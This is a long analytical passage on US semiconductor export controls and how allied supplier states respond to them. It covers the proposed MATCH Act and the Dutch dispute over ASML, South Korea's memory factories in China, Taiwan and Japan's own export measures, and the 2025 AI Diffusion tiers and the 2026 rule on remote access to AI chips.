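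| Provision | Bill as introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Policy on licences for listed factories | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

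In both versions, the government may grant the extension only if an ally is already taking concrete, verifiable steps towards equally strict controls. An ally that wants more time to argue against the policy would not qualify.

The committee also added an instruction to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers when the US controls take effect, setting out their companies' obligations under American law and the penalties for breaking it. If the Dutch government declined to align with those controls, ASML's chief executive would get instructions from BIS about machines built in the Netherlands.

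The committee version also refers to the 2024 exemption, listing removal of existing exemptions for allied countries among the methods the Commerce Department may use. The United States could always withdraw what the Dutch government gained from that exemption, and Congress is now proposing when to do so.

The Senate's version for the defence bill keeps the 150 days and the extension of up to 90. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate version would require restrictions only if diplomacy had run its course and further delay would materially harm US national security. Those conditions would give an administration more discretion not to impose restrictions than the House text does.

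By early December 2026, Congress was close to adding the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports from unnamed sources that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it, along with two bills on AI chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, although it has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

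Negotiators reportedly softened one provision so that the law would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines, rather than forbid the work outright. The final deadline is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the deadline for allies at eight months, which could mean the committee's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension.

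### Why the sponsors want it

The bill's sponsors want to fix a real weakness in national export controls. If Washington stops Lam Research from selling an etching tool to a Chinese factory and Tokyo Electron sells the factory a similar one, the American company loses the sale and the factory still gets its tool. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls this the "allied gap". The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), the bill's lead Senate sponsor, promises controls that apply uniformly to American and allied companies.

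The argument is different for lithography, where ASML is not taking sales from an American rival because no American company makes immersion machines. The concern is that DUV machines make China's other equipment useful. Chinese engineers have used them to print advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

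The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. All of that growth came after the Dutch licensing rule took effect. This strongly supports the sponsors' claim that the Dutch controls left a large gap, though not every machine makes AI chips.

Servicing matters to the sponsors because a sales ban does not affect machines already in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. It also reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories (the share of chips that are usable) would fall within 12 to 18 months.

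Supporters also want to stop Chinese companies from buying machines for an older factory and later moving them to an advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that the bill would therefore consider companies and their affiliations as well as individual plants. This makes sense if the same firm runs both kinds of factory, but it also covers more equipment that is never used to make AI chips.

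A further aim is to limit American presidents' power over the chip controls. ChinaTalk points out that an administration can now change them as it likes, and that BIS has not substantively updated them since December 2024. Once the core controls are in a statute, no president acting alone could remove them before the act expires. Five years of fixed rules could help the Dutch, because they would know what to expect, but would also leave their prime minister with less to negotiate at the White House.

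John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Het Financieele Dagblad that the Netherlands and the United States share a security interest. In his view, Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that new restrictions would make Chinese competitors develop faster.

The evidence does not settle that dispute. Bernstein, a brokerage, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026. The share rose even though ASML kept selling DUV machines to China throughout those years. But the United States was also tightening its controls on other tools, which may have contributed to the rise.

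The effectiveness of a wider ban is also in doubt. The Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips from DUV machines at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%, and that Chinese chipmakers may be unable to shrink their circuits further. The same machines also make older chips for cars and consumer electronics. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, one of the most common older types, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

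The bill has a commercial purpose as well as a security one. The committee version forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to companies from allied countries. Equal treatment of toolmakers is a fair demand, but it gives American firms an interest in tighter Dutch controls whether or not those controls improve security.

The sponsors have a good explanation of why Washington wants aligned controls, but that does not by itself give Washington a right to impose them. If the Netherlands had declined to adopt the controls, Criddle's argument from self-determination would count against imposing them.

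### How the Dutch have responded

Dutch cabinet members travelled to Washington twice within a few months to argue against the bill. After the second visit, in June 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma objected to the idea that the United States could impose measures on the Netherlands. He said export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction, and that the core of the Dutch economy was "a matter for us to decide", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

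Sjoerdsma defended the Dutch government's right to decide but did not oppose all controls on China. His government already restricted exports of EUV and many DUV machines and preferred to judge further applications case by case. Relations were already strained. A week earlier, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had accused ASML of circumventing the restrictions, saying one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it.

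The Dutch also had a great deal of money at stake. Published figures for China's share of ASML's business conflict, mainly because some count all revenue and others probably count only machine sales:

- For 2025, Zhang gives 29.1% of ASML's total net sales, while IO+ gives 33% of revenue. The higher number is probably the share of machine sales without servicing.
- For 2024, the Hindustan Times gives 40% of equipment sales. NL Times puts the highest share of total revenue in the past three years at 36%.
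- For 2026, ASML expects about 20% of total net sales. Its share for the first nine months was 19%.

The total net sales figures are the better guide to what ASML could lose, and they show a sharp fall in 2026. NL Times puts ASML's income from China over the past three years at €27 billion. That is consistent with 2025, when China's 29.1% share of €32.7 billion in revenue came to about €9.5 billion.

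Estimates of the damage from the bill vary even more. According to IO+, Dassen warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. An October IO+ article put the revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion for servicing alone, or up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its sales in China. Dassen's percentages are too large for maintenance contracts alone, so they probably include lost sales of machines that customers would stop buying if nobody could service them.

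The Dutch government hardened its language in November. *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was concentrating on preventing the bill from passing. Sjoerdsma said the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven".

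Five EU countries, including Germany and France, backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He had reportedly asked the ministers to be discreet, for fear of a reaction from Washington, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

The White House told the Europeans that it had not wanted the bill and that Congress was responsible. Ricketts refused to change the bill to protect European industry. A foreign government can bargain with a president, but it has much less to offer a senator who thinks he is protecting his country from China. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, still planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

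As the act became more likely to pass, Sjoerdsma turned to whether the US would implement it. He said the Netherlands and the EU did not want it to, and that this was a choice "that the administration can make", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

That request might succeed under the Senate's conditions, since American officials could find that diplomacy still had a chance. Under the House text, they would have to certify that Dutch controls had the same practical effect as American ones, which would be hard while ASML serviced factories that American companies could not. In either case, the Dutch government would be asking American officials to use their discretion, which is a weak position for a government that says the decision is its own.

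France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if companies such as ASML suffered. One option is the Blocking Statute, a 1996 EU regulation that forbids EU companies to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex. It also bars recognition of foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause them. The European Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also let a company comply if disobeying the foreign law would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

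The statute's record is discouraging for the Dutch. In 2018 the Commission extended the statute to cover the sanctions that the United States had reimposed on Iran, but large European companies such as the oil firm Total still left Iran because they valued their American business more. The statute is also hard to enforce against a company that claims to have dropped a customer for commercial reasons, because a court must then work out the real motive.

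ASML would be in a harder position than Total because it needs American components to build its machines. If the EU forbade it to obey the MATCH Act, it would have to choose between European and American penalties, and European law could not replace any American parts it lost. China has added to the pressure with decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

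The statute might still be useful as a bargaining threat. If an administration never wanted the law, the EU could persuade it to apply the law loosely by making enforcement more damaging to an allied company. The statute would be much less useful for guaranteeing that Chinese customers got their machines.

### What The Hague can stop and what it can allow

The Dutch government can block ASML's exports. Nothing in the MATCH Act would force ASML to deliver an EUV machine that the government had refused to license. Its 2019 refusal to license one for China has held for seven years, and China still has no EUV machine from ASML unless Lutnick's disputed accusation is correct.

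But the Netherlands has used this veto only when the United States wanted it to. A harder test of its independence would be to withhold machines from a factory that the United States wanted to equip, such as one of TSMC's plants in Arizona. IO+ reports that Dutch critics see ASML as Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage and complain that their government has given in to American pressure for years.

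The caution is reasonable because withholding machines would hurt ASML's best customers and invite the United States to cut off ASML's supply of American components. Each country can do the other serious harm, so a Dutch threat would be hard to believe except in an extreme dispute. The veto probably protects the Netherlands against some demands, but nobody has shown how many.

The Dutch government's power to permit exports has become much weaker since 2019, when American law let it decide whether to allow the first EUV sale. By late 2023, ASML needed an American licence to export two of its DUV models in some cases, and the Dutch government regained control of those decisions only after tightening its own rules. Since December 2024, Dutch approval has been enough for many exports because of an exemption that the American government wrote and could cancel.

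Within that exemption, the Dutch still let ASML service machines in advanced Chinese factories despite American objections, while American toolmakers could not. This is the best evidence for the dispersal claim in the Dutch case, because a supplier state disagreed with Washington and its decision took effect.

The MATCH Act would remove most of that freedom. If The Hague adopted equivalent controls, Dutch officials would usually refuse the licences. If it did not, American officials would decide, and would usually refuse sales to the listed factories too. The Dutch could choose which government handled the applications, but the policy would be much the same. Even the softened servicing rule would make ASML's work depend on American permission.

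Under the act, a Chinese buyer would still need approval from both governments. Authority would remain divided in that sense, but only one government would have written the conditions for allowing the sale.

The Netherlands has also had more of a say than most countries could expect. Its ministers met their American counterparts, its neighbours supported it, and the US trade representative joined the EU ministers by video. The bill's servicing restrictions became softer while toolmakers and allied governments lobbied against it, though it is unclear whose objections led to the change. A country that only buys cars or electronics containing China's older chips could also face tighter supplies under the bill, which does not require anyone to consult that country.

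## South Korea, Taiwan and Japan: what the other supplier states have done

South Korea, Taiwan and Japan depend on the United States for more than components. South Korean chipmakers own factories in China that need American tools. Taiwan counts on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. Japan hosts more American troops than any other country, and its toolmakers compete with American ones.

Since 2022, the three governments have mostly followed American policy on chips. Japan's restrictions on exports of chip materials to South Korea, which began in 2019, and Taiwan's 2025 threat to restrict chip exports to South Africa had other purposes. These two cases are the best available tests of whether a supplier state can use its position on its own.

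### South Korea's factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. It also makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. The two firms make most high-bandwidth memory, though not at these factories. The factories use American tools, so the rules BIS issued in October 2022 could have stopped them from replacing or adding equipment.

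The US Bureau of Industry and Security first gave both firms a one-year exemption. On 13 October 2023, it updated their standing authorizations under its Validated End-User programme (*Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership*, 2023). After reviewing a named factory once under this programme, the US government lets suppliers ship approved items there without a licence for each shipment. A committee of officials from several American departments decides which factories qualify. The South Korean government could lobby the committee but had no seat on it.

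Less than two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the arrangement. Its press release of 29 August 2025, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, called the programme a loophole and noted that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the administration was particularly concerned about loopholes that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. BIS intended to license the Korean firms to run their existing factories but not to expand or upgrade them.

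The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed both firms' Chinese subsidiaries and the former Intel plant from the list with effect from 31 December. BIS gave no reason beyond the committee's decision and issued the text without inviting comments, as American export law allows. It expected 1,000 extra licence applications a year at about half an hour each, or 495 hours in total. That estimate covers the time spent filling in forms, but not any losses from delay or refusal.

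Shortly before the deadline, the US government approved both firms' tool shipments for 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC received a similar annual licence for its factory in Nanjing, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The factories could keep running, but their owners now had to apply for approval every year.

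Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were spending more on upgrading their Chinese NAND lines through 2027, even though a one-year licence is a poor basis for investing in equipment that lasts much longer. Either the American policy against upgrades allowed some of them, or the firms were relying on tools it did not cover.

SK Hynix also tried to use investment in the United States as leverage. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York. It wanted licences to install American tools in empty space at Dalian, arguing that the extra production would help pay for the New York plants. *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (The Korea Times, 2026), which is based on unnamed sources, describes nearly ten meetings between Solidigm executives and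 Commerce officials after late August 2026. Kessler would not allow more American tools to expand or upgrade the plant, although his department never formally refused the licence. The two sides were also negotiating a separate licence for the equipment needed to maintain Dalian in 2027.

Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December, still without the licences. Washington's position was probably not the only cause. The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York* also mentions a slowdown in the NAND market and a federal tax credit due to expire at the end of the year. Still, the leading supplier of a component in severe shortage could not get permission to equip its own factory, even after offering Washington an investment it wanted.

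The South Korean government was working behind the scenes to free the equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*. In theory it could have threatened to withhold high-bandwidth memory, which American AI companies could not replace quickly. But those companies are the Korean memory makers' best customers, and BIS could respond by cutting off the tools needed to make the memory.

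### How American controls reached Korean memory

The factory authorizations apply to American tools sent to China. The control on high-bandwidth memory goes further because it covers a product that Korean firms make in South Korea.

BIS introduced this control on 2 December 2024, in the same rule that extended its authority over foreign chipmaking machines. According to the BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), companies had until 31 December to comply with most of the rule. The deadline probably explains why Samsung shipped so much of this memory to China that month.

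Thompson Hine, an American law firm, explains that the control covers foreign memory through a new foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. For a stack of memory that Samsung makes in South Korea, the rule works as follows:

1. BIS measures how much data the stack can move per second for each square millimetre of its area. The threshold is two gigabytes per second, which every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded.
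2. Samsung's factory uses American tools, so the stack counts as a direct product of American technology.
3. If the stack is going to China, Samsung needs a licence from BIS. An exception covers some shipments to American and allied-owned companies there.

No step requires a decision by the South Korean government. American officials may have consulted Seoul, but the control would have taken effect even if Seoul had objected. A briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), describes the foreign direct product rule as "forcing de facto compliance by other nations", which is accurate for Korean memory chips.

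Washington has since let the same kind of memory into China inside American chips. LatestLY's *Korean Chipmakers Face Critical Trade-offs over China Exports Post Trump-Xi Talks* (2026) summarises reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 by about ten Chinese companies, each limited to 75,000 chips. Together, the companies could buy up to about 750,000 chips, all containing high-bandwidth memory, much of it Korean.

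There is a security argument for treating the two sales differently, because Chinese companies can use separate stacks of memory to build their own AI chips, whereas an H200 is already a finished product. Korean firms also earn money from the memory they sell to Nvidia. But Washington decided which sale to block and which to allow, and it allowed the one made by an American company.

### Taiwan's blacklist and its quarrel with South Africa

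In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply with strategic high-tech goods. The United States had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and its foreign direct product rule had already forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei.

Taiwan's listing therefore changed little for TSMC's most advanced chips, but it made unlicensed sales an offence under Taiwanese law, including sales of materials and equipment that American rules might not cover. Taiwan also had its own reasons to act, since China claims the island and researchers had found TSMC-made silicon in a Huawei AI chip in 2024. Huawei appeared to have obtained the silicon through another TSMC customer.

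The dispute with South Africa was over Taiwan's office in Pretoria. The office had served as a de facto embassy after South Africa broke off official relations with Taiwan in the 1990s in favour of Beijing. Taiwan says that in 2023, shortly after hosting a summit attended by Chinese leader Xi Jinping, South Africa began pressing it to move the office to Johannesburg, according to Daily Investor. A formal notice followed in April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Pressure Shreds Taiwan’s Ties With South Africa* (2025).

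South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation described moving Taiwan's office from Pretoria to Johannesburg as normal practice, because embassies are located in capital cities and Johannesburg is the country's economic hub. It considered six months a reasonable time to relocate. South Africa also renamed the office the "Taipei Commercial Office in Johannesburg" and stopped calling it a foreign representation, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan's government believed South Africa was giving in to Chinese pressure, and at the end of July 2025 it warned that it might restrict chip exports in response.

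On 23 September, Taiwan's economics ministry announced that exporters would soon need approval to ship 47 products, including integrated circuits and memory, to South Africa. The Common Sense (2025), a South African outlet, quoted what appeared to be the ministry's notice, which accused South Africa of endangering national security. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described the measure as Taiwan's first use of its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

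Two days later, the ministry suspended the plan. The foreign ministry had requested this because South Africa had agreed to talks about the office, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025). The Citizen (2025) reports that Taiwan had expressed discomfort with using its key technology export as a diplomatic weapon. The 60-day notice period would have run until late November, so the restrictions never took effect.

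Taiwan got a meeting by making the threat, but no promise that its office could stay in Pretoria. It had exported only about $4 million of the listed goods to South Africa the previous year. Chris Hattingh of the Centre for Risk Analysis in Johannesburg told African Business (*Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls*, 2025) that the immediate effect on South Africa's technology sector would have been minimal. He did see a risk for carmakers that rely on imported chips.

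So Taiwan could act alone in using its chip industry for a purpose unrelated to chips, but it did so against a small customer and for two days. A similar threat involving AI chips would be much harder to carry out. TSMC makes most of them for American companies, which sell them to the final buyers, often inside servers that other firms assemble elsewhere. If Taiwan tried to keep Nvidia's chips out of South Africa, it would be interfering with an American company's sales and might need American help to trace the chips.

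The episode gives the dispersal claim some support, since Taiwan acted without needing Washington's approval. But this did not help South Africa, because a second government had now claimed the right to attach conditions to the chips it supplied, in this case over the location of an office.

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan adopted its main controls through its own legal process. The trade ministry published a draft on 31 March 2023 and accepted public comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023). The ministry issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July.

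Japan's rules added 23 types of equipment to the list of goods that need an export licence, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography, testing and annealing, which heats wafers to change their properties. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that the controls apply to every destination, although much of the press had described them as aimed at China. The application process is simpler for exports to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*.

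The ministry's authority came from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which requires exporters to get the government's permission to send abroad goods and technology that could threaten international security. A ministerial ordinance sets out the technical details, so the ministry could add the 23 types by amending it, without a vote in parliament. The ministry also decides each application, and Japanese law does not require it to refuse applications to export to China.

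Arab News Japan (2023) reported, when the ministry issued the final rules, that the United States had called on Japan and the Netherlands to take steps similar to its own. The ministry had full legal control over a decision that Washington had asked it to make. It did not copy American policy completely, since Japanese companies could still service machines in Chinese factories, as ASML could.

The list covers equipment, so it leaves out photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids that coat a wafer before lithography. Japanese firms such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu make most of the world's supply, including nearly all of the kind that EUV machines need. A chip factory uses up photoresist continuously, so withholding it would affect existing factories as well as new ones.

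Japan has already used this position against another supplier state. In July 2019 it began requiring individual licences for exports of photoresists and two other chip materials to South Korea. Japan said South Korea's export controls were too weak, but South Korea considered the measure retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labourers during the Second World War. Japan approved enough shipments for Korean chip production to continue, and Korean companies looked for other sources. Japan lifted the last restrictions on the three materials in March 2023, after South Korea proposed to pay the compensation itself.

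Japan's export restrictions on South Korea are a better example of an independent veto than Taiwan's two-day announcement. Japan did not need American approval to restrict important materials for an American ally's largest industry, and it kept some of the restrictions for more than three years. They also gave Korean firms a strong reason to depend less on Japan, which may help explain why governments seldom use such a veto.

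### How much freedom each government has

| | South Korea | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Licenses its own exports, but US rules also cover its memory and chipmaking machines | Licenses its own exports, but US rules also cover chips made with American tools | Licenses its own exports; exempt from the December 2024 US rule on machines |
| Dependence on US security | Defence treaty and about 28,500 US troops | US arms sales, but no defence treaty | Defence treaty and about 55,000 US troops |
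| Dependence on US technology | American tools at home and in China | American tools, design software and customers | American components in many machines |
| Public refusal of a US request | No clear example on chips | Refused in 2025 to split chip production equally | No open refusal, but continued servicing in China |

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that half of the chips Americans need should come from factories in the United States. On 1 October 2025, the week after Taiwan suspended the South African measure, its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree to such a split. The proposal was about where companies build factories, not about who may buy chips. Even so, Taiwan refused Washington the most openly of the three governments despite having the weakest security guarantee. This is probably because many Taiwanese believe that the island's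 factories give other countries a reason to defend it.

The lack of a clear Korean refusal is weak evidence of obedience, since allies often settle disagreements in private. The December 2024 exemption is more informative because it left Japan free to license its own machines, while South Korea's toolmakers came directly under the American rule. Companies in both countries faced restrictions on sales to China that followed American priorities. Under the MATCH Act, South Korea would face the same choice for more of its equipment.

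### Shared interest or pressure?

These governments may have followed the United States because they shared its goals. American controls slow down China's memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, which are trying to catch up with Samsung and SK Hynix. In *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, a December report for the Korean business site Newsway, 고 (2026) says the MATCH Act would burden the Korean factories in China but could help their owners keep their market power. Cho Yeon-joo, an analyst quoted by LatestLY, argues that easing the controls would be "a negative scenario for Korean memory makers" because Chinese firms could use ASML's immersion machines to make advanced DRAM.

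Not all of the Korean industry shares that interest. LatestLY reports that Korean equipment suppliers saw a possible easing as a chance to sell more to China. Park Jae-geun, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Hanyang University, thought the threat to the memory makers would remain limited unless China also gained access to EUV machines.

The argument that South Korea is under American pressure rests on what Washington can withhold. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that American policy places heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The pressure extends beyond export licences to tariffs. In September 2026, South Korea was still negotiating over American chip tariffs, on the understanding that its firms would not be worse off than their competitors, according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks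 with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026). South Korea therefore has good reason not to start a second dispute, over licences for Dalian.

It is hard to tell whether Japan and Taiwan restricted exports for their own security or because the United States encouraged them to. Both consider China a military threat and might have restricted some exports anyway. But Japan acted after its 2023 understanding with Washington, and Taiwan blacklisted two companies years after the United States did.

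The Korean case is clearer. If Seoul had been free to write the rules, it would probably have kept advanced tools from CXMT and YMTC while exempting Korean-owned factories in China. The 2023 authorizations came close to that, and both Korean firms benefited. Shared interest can explain why South Korea accepted restrictions on its firms' Chinese competitors, but not why it lost the authorizations, which the United States withdrew on its own authority, partly to benefit American companies.

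## US rules for everyone else's data centres: the 2025 tiers and the November 2026 rule

Unlike South Korea, whose memory makers had something Washington needed, most countries hold no chokepoint. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration set ceilings on how many AI chips those countries could buy, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The Trump administration's own rule, issued in November 2026, has no national ceilings, but it lets American officials decide whether a foreign data centre may serve certain customers.

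### The three tiers of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in any country. It covered every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, which is less than a third of an H100's. BIS wanted the largest clusters of chips, and the most advanced models trained on them, to stay in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. It argued that such models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. Exceptions to this requirement sorted countries into three groups.

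Eighteen allies got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose them because their governments had taken measures against diversion and it expected their firms to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The list included all four other supplier states.

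Companies headquartered in these countries could generally buy chips without a licence if they first signed a certificate. They had to promise not to resell the chips to a company from outside the group, or rent it enough compute to train one of the most advanced models, without BIS's authorization. A German cloud firm with Taiwanese-made chips in Frankfurt would therefore have needed American permission to serve a Brazilian AI developer on that scale.

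The most restricted tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. They include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing restrictions on them and would refuse licences by default.

Every other country was in the middle group, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India, Brazil and Kenya. Buyers there could get chips by several routes, each with its own limit.

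| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country | 790 million in total for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

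Once a country had used up its ordinary allocation, BIS would refuse further licences. A government could get its allocation raised by up to 100% if it promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. The State and Commerce Departments would negotiate these promises and decide whether they were good enough.

The approved companies could grow much larger, and their chips did not count towards the national ceiling. In return, they had to accept security measures and disclose their business with governments and armed forces in the embargoed countries. BIS set their limits about one year, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Middle-tier countries could therefore build big data centres, but the plan was for companies from these countries to stay behind the frontier.

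Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could apply for one authorization that covered data centres in most of the world. Companies that received it had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A Japanese company with 100,000 H100s could have installed at most 7,000 of them in Malaysia. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

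The framework also covered AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. BIS required a licence to export unpublished weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. If a Swiss company had trained such a model in Zurich, it would have needed an American licence to copy the weights to its own data centre in Brazil, and BIS would normally have refused.

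BIS deliberately left large gaps in this control. The control did not cover published weights, or closed models less capable than the best published one. The framework also put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

A rough calculation shows how tight the national ceiling was. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers often used in training, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 50,000 H100s would reach BIS's own threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model at that threshold, but only by putting its whole three-year allocation of ordinary licences into one cluster.

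BIS set the numbers and planned to review them each year with the US Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The other supplier states, whose firms would have helped make these chips, had no vote on the numbers.

### Protest and withdrawal

BIS put the framework into effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Comments were due the same day, so other governments had four months to object to the tiers, which were already US law, before anyone had to comply with them.

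The European Commission expressed concern on the day of the announcement because the favoured list included only ten of the EU's 27 members. Poland objected to being left out. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. In May, days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. It cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the tiers had downgraded.

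The protests therefore had some influence, since BIS mentioned the diplomatic damage. It is hard to say how much, because a new president took office a week after the framework appeared, American chip companies also opposed it, and no foreign government had to threaten anything. The middle-tier states got what they wanted when American politics changed in their favour, but this gave them no protection if it changed again.

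The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not remove the framework from its regulations until November 2026. For those eighteen months, companies in places such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, and data centres multiplied there. Chinese companies could not legally buy the same chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that, since November 2023, a licence had been necessary for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. But Chinese companies could rent computing power from overseas data centres, which had not been illegal, according to Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules*.

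### Who may rent the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House, with writing the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

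The most important clause applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 chips. At the 2022 price they would cost about $25 million, a modest order for a cloud company. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The clause therefore applies to Chinese companies that rent compute to run models or train small ones, as well as those that want to train the most advanced models.

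BIS made one exception to the threshold, for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. The company must file a report to qualify. BIS will consider all other applications case by case.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites whose networks let them work as one pool. They cannot easily use a middleman either, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the clause also covers a customer from another country that is training a model for a Chinese company.

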